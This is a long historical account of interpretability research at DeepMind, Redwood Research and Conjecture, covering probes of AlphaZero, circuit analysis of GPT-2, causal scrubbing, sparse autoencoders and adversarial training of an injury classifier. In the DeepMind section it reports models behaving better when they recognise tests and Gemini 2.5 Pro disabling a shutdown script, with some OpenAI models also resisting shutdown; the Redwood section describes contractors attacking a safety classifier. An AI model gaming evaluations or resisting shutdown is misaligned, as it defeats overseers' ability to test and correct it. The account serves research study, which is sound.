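In early 2023 the Alignment team presented its strategy to trainees in the MATS programme. The strategy divided alignment research into components and enablers. A component is part of the effort to build an aligned model, such as training it on human feedback or correcting a goal it has learned wrongly. An enabler makes it easier to get the components right, mainly by detecting models with dangerous properties. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects the team's posts on these questions. Vika is the pen name of team member Victoria Krakovna, whose own article on components and enablers is in the collection. None of the titles mentions interpretability, which fits Shah's remark that the work was unpublished.

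Interpretability was an enabler of alignment rather than an alignment technique itself, because looking inside a model does not change it. The team pictured training as a path through possible models that would, by default, lead to a capable and dangerous one. The aim was to find a key point on the path, such as one where training had rewarded deception, and use an alignment technique there to steer training toward a better model. To do this, researchers had to notice that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, which they might do by reading its internal activity or by cross-examining it to check whether its answers were consistent.

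Interpretability mattered a lot to the team because, in the disaster it considered most likely, a model trained on human feedback starts to seek power and hides the fact, and nobody finds out in time, partly because interpretability is hard. The team hoped its methods would help early, when training could still produce either a safe model or a hostile one. At that stage researchers have some advantages over the model, since they can restart training, choose its data and examine what it has learned. The team did not expect the methods to withstand a superintelligent system that was already hostile.

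The team was less confident than OpenAI that the components would work by default, so it relied more on enablers. It described interpretability as one of its three big bets, along with capability evaluations and scalable oversight (helping people supervise systems that are better than they are at a task). OpenAI's alignment plan of August 2022 had mentioned interpretability only as an area of underinvestment. The strategy was the alignment team's own, and DeepMind had not officially endorsed it.

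In 2022 the project was not clearly a dedicated interpretability team. It had staff and a purpose, but no published results or distinctive agenda. It was also part of a portfolio of projects that were supposed to compete on how much they reduced risk. By early 2023 it had a named lead and a prominent place in the strategy, and outsiders had begun to call it a team.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

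DeepMind's best-known interpretability study of the period, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), was not part of the alignment team's portfolio. It examined a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. Its authors included Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive; Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion; and three researchers from Google Brain, then a separate group.

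The AlphaZero study's aim was mainly scientific. Researchers had found human concepts in several networks, such as CLIP, but those networks had learned from data that people produced. AlphaZero had trained without any human games. If its network still contained human concepts, other systems probably would too. Otherwise, a more detailed study was unlikely to be worthwhile.

The team used linear probes. It took 100,000 games from a database of human chess, recorded the network's activations in a large sample of the positions, and calculated the value of each concept in the same positions. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation of a position combines separate scores for things like king safety and mobility. The team added 116 of its own, such as whether a player has a pair of bishops. For a concept with numerical values, a probe predicts the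 value as

ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

where z₁ to zₙ are the 16,384 activations in one layer. The weights are chosen to keep the squared error (c − ĉ)² small on average, with a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes most of them to zero. The probe can therefore use only a small part of the layer. A more powerful probe might have learned the concept by itself, which would say little about AlphaZero.

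The team scored each probe on positions it had not seen during training:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

c̄ is the concept's average value. If always guessing the average gives a total squared error of 100 and the probe's total is 20, r² is 0.8. As controls, the team trained probes that used the raw board position instead of the activations, and probes that predicted random numbers instead of a concept. It repeated the procedure for each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during training, to see what the network had learned, when, and in which layer.

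Once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps, probes could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Many other concepts became easier to predict at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave very similar results. The probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with better results in later layers. This suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, even though AlphaZero has a separate search procedure for exploring future moves.

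Other concepts were hard to predict, especially those involving pawns. Some, including the overall score for threats, were easiest to predict from early layers and much harder to predict from later ones, so looking only at the last layer would have missed them. McGrath and colleagues thought the network either used this information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe could not read.

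One of the most interesting results came from the positions in which a probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to count such a capture, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to take the capture into account. The errors therefore seem to reflect a real difference between the programs. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage that the team tried, so it had not searched for a convenient example.

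Kramnik provided a partly independent check. Before seeing the other results, he studied samples of 100 games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from 16,000 steps valued the pieces only crudely, the one from 32,000 steps valued them well, and later versions were better at judging attacks on the king. The team found roughly the same order when it predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from human concepts, with material first, then king safety and mobility.

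AlphaZero's choice of openings developed differently from that of human players. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 start with the king's pawn, and players later tried a wider range of first moves. AlphaZero started with no preference and narrowed its options. It therefore arrived at many human concepts without repeating the history of human chess.

McGrath and colleagues were careful about what a probe can show, since the network may be using something else that tends to occur with the concept. The usual test is to change the concept and see how the network responds, but this is difficult in chess because changing one concept can change another. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving it out of danger exposes the king to check, which is a separate concept. Researchers could instead change the activations directly, but that might put the network into a state that never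 occurs in play, where its output might be meaningless.

Probes also find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, so the team used another method that breaks activations down into recurring patterns without labels. It produced 36 patterns per layer, or 720 in all. Some were easy to interpret, such as a count of how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. The study also left out AlphaZero's search, which the network needs to play at a superhuman level. The study is good evidence that human concepts are present in the network, but it explains much less about how AlphaZero chooses a move.

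The paper ended with the question of whether people could learn something new from such a system. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) took up that question. It identified patterns in AlphaZero's games that do not occur in human ones, extracted new concepts from the network, and tested whether four leading grandmasters could understand and apply them. Learning from a superhuman system is a different goal from catching a deceptive one, although both require finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance. McGrath was a direct link between the two lines of work, and he lists interpretability for both AlphaZero and language models among his projects at DeepMind.

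### The first results on language models

The first well-known result of the mechanistic work was the compiler described in *Tracr* (2023), which turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers could compile a program that sorts a short list, apply an interpretability method to the resulting model, and see whether the method recovered the program. They could also replace part of a trained model with a compiled part to test whether they had understood what the original part did.

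The paper acknowledged that nobody would ever write a full language model this way. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan later reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that people had used Tracr less than the team had hoped, because compiled models are quite different from trained ones. A method can do well on a compiled model and still fail on a trained one in which features overlap. The team had known about this risk but expected it to matter less.

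Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, as Hassabis told employees in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023). The interpretability team went on to study Chinchilla, DeepMind's own language model, which has 70 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest model in Anthropic's 2022 induction heads study. The team learned much about how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, in particular how it gets from the right answer to the letter beside it. This showed that circuit analysis could work at that size, but only for this narrow step and not for how the model finds the answer.

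A project on factual recall was less successful. The team tried to explain how neurons in a model's early layers look up facts but failed, though it ruled out some simple explanations and found further evidence of superposition.

Another project reduced the computation needed to find the parts of a model that matter for a given behaviour. The most reliable method, activation patching, replaces the activity of one component at a time and runs the model again, so GPT-3 would need 9,216 runs for its attention heads alone. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of every component from two forward runs and one backward run, which calculates how small changes would affect the output. The team found and fixed two flaws in attribution patching, and the improved version's results came very close to those of activation patching.

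### Nanda's arrival and the work on sparse autoencoders

Neel Nanda, who now leads the team, joined in early 2023 after working on Anthropic's first papers about transformers and then doing independent research. In his interview with AXRP just before the move, he said he held himself to the extremely high standard of knowing which algorithms a model runs between its input and its output. He thought it could be a mistake to be too goal-directed in basic science, and he expected good explanations to prove useful in ways he could not predict.

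Nanda also said that interpretability would be reasonably useful even if a large group needed two years to check one model for signs of misalignment. It would be better if they could tell within a day whether a model was deceptive, and better still if other alignment researchers could use automated checks. He worried most that publishing might help companies build more capable models. He suspected that Anthropic's work had inspired the developers of one proposed rival to the transformer, who had compared their design with induction heads.

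DeepMind's wider AGI Safety and Alignment team kept growing, by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024. By then mechanistic interpretability was one of its subteams and one of its three big bets, though Shah and colleagues still called it a "potential enabler" for other safety work.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. If it works well, researchers can study those features instead of polysemantic neurons. The team designed two improved versions and checked in blind tests that their features were no harder to interpret. It also released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of Google's 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter open-weight models, which were small enough for academics to use but large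 enough to behave in interesting ways. Outsiders now had ready-made tools as well as weights, which Anthropic had not provided with Garcon.

### The pragmatic turn

Nanda had changed his mind about full reverse-engineering by July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him. The team explained its new approach that December. It would choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and measure progress by "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. One proxy task resembles the auditing game that OpenAI's Clarity team played, except that researchers look for a hidden goal.

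The sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team had judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of features. Its new versions scored better, but the error never came close to zero, and nobody knew how small it had to be. Practical tests then gave mostly disappointing results. The team had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Team member János Kramár lists a progress update whose title mentions both the negative results and the decision to give this research lower priority. The team still considered sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

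In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues also point out that when researchers disable one part of a model, another may take over its job and hide what the first part did. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use software tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace than a single prediction. These models had also begun to do things that safety researchers could previously only imagine, such as recognising that they were being tested.

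In the team's favourite example, which came from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on some tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. Subtracting that direction while the model was running raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might also have carried something that caused the bad behaviour, so researchers have to check for that before they trust the result.

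DeepMind's own example was an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, without looking inside the model, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown did, Gemini always complied. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain every such case.

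The new approach was partly a return to the 2022 rule that every project must explain how it reduces existential risk. Work on sparse autoencoders had a plausible explanation, since a readable version of any activation would make many safety tasks easier. That was a reason to start the work, but the team could not use it to judge whether the work was succeeding. Proxy tasks are meant to provide that check, and the team now tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising.

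The strongest objection is one Nanda himself raised in 2023, that basic science suffers when researchers focus too much on a goal. A reader of the December post argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, least of all within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be right, and that the team disagrees internally about how much undirected research to do. They answer that most interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so one more person would probably do more good on a practical problem, though they admit that it is hard to tell how many people still work on full reverse-engineering. Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of the more ambitious aim a few days later. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both posts, argued that each side had got something right and missed something.

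The team says that it has a lot of autonomy and denies that it changed course to prove its value to Google. Its negative results would have been reason enough to change. Still, its work has moved closer to Google's products. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team helped build probes that detect misuse of Gemini, Google's main family of models. These probes are similar to those in the AlphaZero study but have a more practical use. The old objection that a probe does not show that the model uses a concept matters less for a monitor, as long as its warnings stay accurate when people try new kinds of misuse.

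The team also investigates suspicious behaviour, as it did in the shutdown case, to find out whether a model meant harm. That investigation was easy because Gemini had written out its reasoning in English. Future models may do more of their reasoning internally, and Shah and Farquhar describe preparing for this as a key goal of the interpretability work.

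## Redwood Research's move from adversarial training to interpretability

Redwood Research began working on interpretability in late 2021 while continuing its adversarial training research, and by mid-2023 it had largely moved away from both. An organisation has added a line of research, rather than switched to it, if the earlier line still has staff and plans after the new one begins.

The nonprofit Redwood Research began empirical safety research in mid-2021 with about six technical staff, all working on adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. In late 2021 it divided its research between adversarial training and interpretability, and the original project shrank to four people. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer in this period, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined around December 2021, give the fullest account of this change in *The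 inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published in January 2026. In August 2022 Filan still introduced Ziegler as the leader of Redwood's adversarial training team in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The team announced new experiments a month later.

### The injury classifier

Redwood's first project was to build a story-writing system that would never add an injury to a story. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a powerful AI system might cause. Ziegler told Filan that developers of such a system would face two problems. They might be unable to judge whether its actions were good, and even if they could, they might be unable to check every action once the system was in use, when a single failure could be irreversible. The injury project addressed the second problem. A person rather than a program had to judge whether the system had added an injury, which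 made the task slower to study but more realistic.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, describe a system with two parts. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and proposes a fourth. A classifier then estimates how likely the new sentence is to introduce an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system throws the sentence away and tries another. The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, then attacked it in three ways and retrained it on the failures:

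- **By hand.** Contractors wrote snippets and watched the classifier's score. They could submit any injury that scored below 0.05.
- **By paraphrase.** GPT-3 rewrote the contractors' snippets, and people labelled the versions that the classifier had let through.
- **With a tool.** Contractors could click on a word and see possible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The tool also highlighted in yellow the words that most affected the score, which is a form of feature attribution.

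The team then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a failure:

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67 minutes). On ordinary stories, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, so few that this test could hardly have shown an improvement. Both also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This did little harm, because the system could generate another, and human raters liked the filtered sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones.

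People using the tool could still fool the classifier in about 26 minutes. After the paper came out, Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a story in which a peaceful conversation about flowers and a garden is followed by "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, low enough to let it through.

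In September 2022 Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, said the team had fallen well short of its target. He thought one likely reason was that the team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline injuries and the classifier got little training on blatant ones. Another was that the team retrained it too rarely, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. If so, the doubled times are weak evidence of how it would perform against a new kind of attack.

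The choice of task was also a problem, because the classifier could fail just by not recognizing that a sentence described an injury. A larger model would have understood more, but using one would have taught the team little about alignment, where the worry is a model that does harm despite understanding what it is doing.

Ziegler did not think the project had shown that adversarial training fails, since the team's own mistakes could explain the result. He also regretted the tone of Redwood's first announcement, which had made the results sound better than they were. Shlegeris later said that Redwood felt pressure to look competent because it was competing with Anthropic for staff.

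The adversarial training team planned to continue with simpler tasks that a program could check, so the work still had a leader and a team nearly a year after Redwood started on interpretability. The disappointment with the injury project also came too late to explain the interpretability work, because Redwood's leaders thought the project had gone pretty well when Redwood divided its research in late 2021.

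Redwood also turned to interpretability because Anthropic's researchers had shown it the unpublished work that became "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", and the field looked promising. Shlegeris thought interpretability suited him because he was good at mathematics and at inventing concepts. Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and often advised Redwood, thought the idea was reasonable. Shlegeris now thinks his own talents were a poor basis for the decision, because the field needed simple experiments more than new mathematics.

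### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Redwood's best-known interpretability result began when Shlegeris suggested finding the biggest circuit ever. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure gets the right answer by listing the names so far, crossing out any that appears twice, and returning the one remaining.

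GPT-2 small is good at this. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The researchers measured the strength of this preference by the difference, d, between the scores the model gives the two names:

P(Mary) ÷ P(John) = eᵈ

The average difference was 3.56. At that value the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

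The team used a method it called path patching to find out which attention heads produce the preference. For each sentence, it made a second version with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar the same but left no right answer. It then ran the model on the original sentence while replacing one head's output to one destination with that head's output from the second version. If the preference for "Mary" fell sharply, that head had been supplying information the model needed.

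The team started at the output and worked backwards. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the answer. Three of them attended to "Mary" and copied the name to the output. The team then looked for heads that influenced where these three attended, found four, and went on to the heads that those four relied on. The finished circuit has 26 heads of seven types:

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
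|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Detects that "John" has appeared before |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | Uses that information to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
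| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the ordinary name movers are disabled |

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the circuit includes 18% of them. Most of those heads matter only at one or two positions in the sentence, so the share falls to 1.1% when each head is counted separately at each position.

The team checked both what individual types of attention head do and whether they matter. For instance, it calculated what a name mover head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

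Some of the heads were unexpected. The negative name movers work against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues could only guess that they keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong. The backup name movers are a problem for ablation because they take over when researchers disable the ordinary name movers, which makes the ordinary ones look less important than they are. DeepMind's team still cited this kind of compensation as an obstacle in 2025.

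Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for an explanation of this kind:

1. **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone does the task about as well as the whole model.
2. **Completeness:** the circuit contains every component that the model uses for the task.
3. **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing irrelevant to the task.

The team ran the circuit alone by replacing the activity of everything outside it with an average over sentences with unrelated names. The average keeps constant information, such as the fact that a name belongs in a certain place, but removes which name it is. Setting the activity to zero had given noisy results.

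Faithfulness is the easiest test to pass. A circuit without the backup heads could still do the task well, because those heads contribute little until other heads fail, but it would be incomplete. The 26-head circuit did much better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it still failed the hardest tests, as the paper acknowledges in its introduction.

The study also left out the layers of ordinary neurons. Disabling any one of these layers after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore depends on parts of the model that the study did not explain. The team had also picked the task partly because a simple procedure solves it, so their success was weak evidence that researchers could explain any given model behavior.

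Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because it could compare its findings with existing knowledge of the circuit. But the circuit is now so well known that it has become less useful as a test, because an AI agent that appears to find it may be remembering it. In an example printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the main types of head and what they do, though it credits the discovery to Anthropic.

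### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues had designed their tests around one kind of circuit. Redwood's interpretability team wanted a procedure that could check almost any explanation, so that researchers would not have to invent new experiments each time. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, pointed out that ordinary ablation can show that a component matters but is poorly suited to testing claims about what information it carries. Causal scrubbing tests both, in three steps:

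1. **State the hypothesis.** Divide the model into parts. For each part that matters, write down what it computes and which other parts it depends on.
2. **Swap activations.** Replace each part's activation with its activation on a different input for which, according to the hypothesis, it computes the same thing. If the hypothesis treats a part as irrelevant, take its activation from any input at all. Make as many swaps at once as the hypothesis allows.
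3. **Measure what survives.** Compare the model's average error with and without the swaps. If the hypothesis is right, the two should be about the same.

The report illustrates this with a toy model that reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of them is. Part C does nothing useful. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4):

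| Part | Value for (5, 6, 7) | Value for (8, 0, 4) | Can they be swapped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: is the first number above 3? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: is the second number above 3? | Yes | No | No |
| D: is either number above 3? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: irrelevant | – | – | Yes |

Suppose someone wrongly claimed that A checks whether the first number is odd. The procedure would then treat 5 and 1 as interchangeable. On the input (5, 0, 7), the model should answer yes because 5 is above 3, but it would answer no if A's activation came from an input beginning with 1. Over many inputs, such swaps would raise the average error and expose the mistake.

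Chan and colleagues warned that a good score does not prove a hypothesis, because the procedure cannot rule out every wrong one. A vague hypothesis can also score well more easily, because it allows few swaps that could lower its score. The team advised starting with a broad claim, making it gradually more specific, and checking whether the score holds up.

The team tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets match, and on induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The bracket task shows how the procedure can expose a plausible but incomplete explanation. If the hypothesis were that the model only compares the number of opening and closing brackets, the procedure would treat "())(" and "(())" as equivalent, because each has two of both. But the brackets in "())(" do not match, so a model that had learned the task would start making mistakes.

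When the team scored explanations of model behaviours that researchers had proposed over the years, Shlegeris called the scores "pretty unimpressive". Redwood's leaders had believed that some of these behaviours were well understood. A low-scoring explanation may correctly describe one mechanism but miss many smaller ones, which Greenblatt thinks is common. Someone who wants to know whether a model is safe needs to understand those smaller mechanisms too.

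Causal scrubbing was probably Redwood's most important contribution to interpretability, because it gave researchers a way to find out how much their explanations had missed. Thomas also ranked it above the indirect object study, which showed how much a small team could work out about one behaviour.

### REMIX

In the winter of 2022–23 Redwood ran REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment. It temporarily brought in 30 to 50 mostly junior people to do interpretability research, when Redwood had at most about 15 researchers of its own. Chan and colleagues had advertised it in the causal scrubbing report, with an application deadline of 8 November.

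REMIX was partly an experiment in staffing. Clarity's researchers had spent months on a few neurons, and nobody knew whether a large group of newcomers could speed up such work. Chan and colleagues hoped that more systematic methods, including a standard test for explanations, would let interpretability expand to larger teams, since a newcomer could then check an explanation without years of experience.

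Redwood had some reason to think it could teach so many people, because it had run a three-week machine learning course for about 40 in December 2021. Shlegeris believes that perhaps a majority of them now work on AI safety. But supervising original research is harder than teaching known material. In the spring of 2023, outside critics reported that many REMIX projects had too little mentoring and had failed in foreseeable ways. They based this on private conversations, so it is hard to check.

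Redwood was training its largest group of interpretability researchers, through REMIX, while its leaders were losing confidence in the field. Greenblatt says that he and Shlegeris were already much more pessimistic about interpretability before the programme began. During a week-long break in the programme, Shlegeris questioned whether the research deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and he became steadily more doubtful.

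Redwood's courses and recruitment were also the largest single source of staff for ARC's evaluations group, which later became METR, supplying three employees and two people on trial. This suggests that Redwood's teaching as a whole was useful, but not that REMIX was a good way to produce research.

### The outside critique and the replies

Critics writing under a pseudonym published a long assessment of Redwood in March 2023. They counted 10 research staff at the time, and said the number had varied between 6 and 15 over two years, or up to 20 with interns. About ten people had left, some in several rounds of layoffs, including two who had co-written the causal scrubbing report. The critics blamed a shortage of senior machine learning researchers for at least two disruptive changes of agenda. They also described burnout, dismissals with little warning, and trial periods as long as four months.

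The critics had a low opinion of most of Redwood's research. They were impressed by the indirect object study but thought it no better than work that pairs of students or independent researchers had done with far less money. They found the failure of the injury project unsurprising, because thousands of researchers had tried for almost a decade to protect image classifiers against much weaker attacks, with limited success. Much of Redwood's other work remained unpublished. The critics credited Redwood with dropping research that was not working, which they said many organisations fail to do.

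Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood and co-wrote the indirect object study, replied that almost any ambitious project looks doomed once it has failed. He thought the injury problem was a good choice but the work was poorly executed. He said that after the paper the team spent several months on simpler versions, made less progress than it wanted, and stopped. In his view, it should have been able to decide that within a month or two.

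Thomas accepted more of the criticism. He called growing too fast Redwood's most important error and said it had put too much strain on inexperienced managers. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, had warned him about this several times. He had worried that waiting for a clear plan would slow learning and deny people a chance to contribute, but he now thought he had been wrong. He denied that Redwood had been unaware of the earlier research on adversarial attacks.

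Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides thought Redwood had hired before it knew what it wanted its researchers to produce. They disagreed mainly about whether more experienced staff would have prevented this. Steinhardt's point about hindsight is fair, but it applies better to the choice of problem than to the hiring, since Thomas had received the warnings at the time.

### Why Redwood reduced the work

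Redwood's interpretability group met the conditions for a dedicated team in 2022. It had its own staff and questions, and the causal scrubbing report refers to it by name. Redwood also paid for several projects at once, which suggests it meant the work to last. But it decided to wind the work down after little more than a year. Its leaders lost confidence in late 2022, especially in December, and by March 2023 the critics understood that Redwood would drop the agenda within six months.

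The causal scrubbing scores were one reason, and another was a mostly unpublished study by Greenblatt of how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He chose the question because it accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's errors, not because he expected a neat answer. He read huge amounts of ordinary web text and tried to break the model's predictions down into the effects of single words, pairs of words, and so on. He found a great many small rules of thumb that added to and subtracted from one another, with no simple way to write them down.

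In the indirect object study, Wang and colleagues started from a task with a simple solution and found a circuit that roughly carries it out. Greenblatt instead studied something the model does all the time, and the mechanism he found was messy. His result came from very small models, some with an unusual design, and he thinks larger ones may be easier to understand in some respects. Most of the work is unpublished, so other researchers cannot easily check it. Still, it suggests that the field's apparent progress depended a lot on the choice of task.

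Shlegeris and Greenblatt also considered what interpretability would be used for, and almost every use they could think of seemed easier to achieve without a human-readable explanation. In early 2023 Redwood looked for problems where access to a model's internals would help researchers more than studying its behaviour alone. In one project, on detecting hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, simple methods worked better than sophisticated ones based partly on causal scrubbing. DeepMind's team reached a similar view of simple methods more than two years later, after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

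Redwood's leaders now judge the episode harshly. Shlegeris says that Redwood should basically not have done interpretability, and Greenblatt attributes many of the mistakes to the team not yet being very good researchers. They made these remarks after Redwood had found more success in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers, and that success may affect how they see the earlier work. Greenblatt also wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and now attempts too little ambitious research.

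## Conjecture, a startup with interpretability in its founding agenda

Conjecture is a for-profit company in London that started with an interpretability agenda and replaced it within a year. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in March 2022 with five early employees. Most of this group came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that trained language models and released the weights. Leahy and Black had co-founded EleutherAI in 2020. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were the largest open-source language models of their time. The founders therefore had the engineering experience that Anthropic had found scarce, but none of them had a record in interpretability like Olah's.

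### Scalable mechanistic interpretability

Conjecture (2022) published its plans on 8 April in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*. Interpretability was one of three research directions, alongside new ways of thinking about language models and a study of the history and philosophy of alignment. The company wanted to follow Olah and the academic researcher David Bau, but with less emphasis on circuits and more on findings that would carry over to models with many billions of parameters. It called this "scalable mechanistic interpretability" and gave three examples:

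- finding where a language model stores a fact, and editing it
- automating the work, for instance by training a language model to label neurons
- studying the high-level algorithms that models use for tasks such as in-context learning

These examples start from questions about the whole model rather than building up from small circuits, and a rougher answer would be acceptable. They were reasonable choices. OpenAI later worked on labelling neurons and DeepMind on how models store facts, both with limited success.

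Conjecture expected interpretability to provide tools for applying alignment proposals to real networks and to make conceptual problems concrete. When asked whether such tools would still work on more general AI systems, Leahy said he expected they would, but he would not explain why in case the explanation was dangerous to publish.

### Why a company with products

Leahy gave that answer and explained the company's form in a public question-and-answer session, *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022). The founders wanted at least $10 million quickly. The charities that paid for alignment research mostly made small or medium grants, and Leahy found that they attached more conditions than venture capitalists did. Taking investors' money also left the founders in full control. Leahy hoped that within five years Conjecture could turn a billion dollars into many teams of 3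 to 10 people, each pursuing a different idea.

The products would be online software built on the company's own language models. Separate teams would build them so that researchers could keep working on alignment. Leahy said this judgement was based on the money available at the time and would change if charitable funders offered $200 million a year.

The founders had considered joining an existing lab, but doubted that one would immediately give them a team to pursue their own ideas. They also wanted to train their own models, whereas Redwood, as they understood it, used public ones. Training gave them control over experiments and let them compare models of different sizes. Leahy also said that some properties might appear only in models close to the best available, which is Olah's argument for working at Anthropic.

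The safety researcher Ethan Perez asked whether profitable products would speed up competition between AI companies. Leahy replied that existing models were already good enough for an almost unlimited number of products, so Conjecture would not need to compete on capabilities. But if customers preferred products built on better models, Conjecture would have to train such models itself or pay a competitor for access to them.

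### Dividing a network into regions

The interpretability team's first large project addressed polysemantic neurons, which had hindered work on circuits since 2020. Its results are in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), whose 11 authors include all three founders.

If features correspond to directions, as "Zoom In" had claimed, doubling all the activations in a layer should make a feature stronger without changing what it is. In a purely linear network, doubling them would double every final score and leave the top answer the same. But when Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. The scaling had kept the direction in that layer the same but had switched some neurons in later layers on or off.

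They therefore looked at which neurons are on. A neuron that sets negative totals to zero, known as a ReLU, is "piecewise linear", because it follows a straight-line formula both when it is on and when it is off. Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and two such neurons:

A = max(0, x + y − 4)

B = max(0, x − y)

output = A + B

Each neuron draws a straight line across the plane of possible inputs, and the two lines divide it into four regions. Within each region the network reduces to one simple formula:

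| Active neurons | Code | Output | Effect of raising y slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 00 | 0 | None |
| A only | 10 | x + y − 4 | Output rises |
| B only | 01 | x − y | Output falls |
| Both | 11 | 2x − 4 | None |

The input (2, 1) activates only B, and the output is 1. Doubling the input to (4, 2) activates both neurons, and the output is 4, not 2. The same change to the input also has different effects in different regions. Raising y slightly would lower the output at (2, 1) but have no effect at (4, 2).

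With more inputs, the lines become flat surfaces and the regions become many-sided shapes called polytopes. Neurons in later layers add boundaries that bend where they meet earlier ones. Black and colleagues call the code in the table a spline code. It has one digit for each neuron, so it identifies the region and shows which neurons took part in the calculation.

Ten neurons allow up to 1,024 codes. Real networks have fewer regions than such counts suggest, but the number still grows exponentially. Nobody could study them one at a time, so the team grouped them. Two neighbouring regions differ by a single neuron, so the network treats inputs in both almost alike unless that neuron has unusually large weights. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby regions that the network handles similarly.

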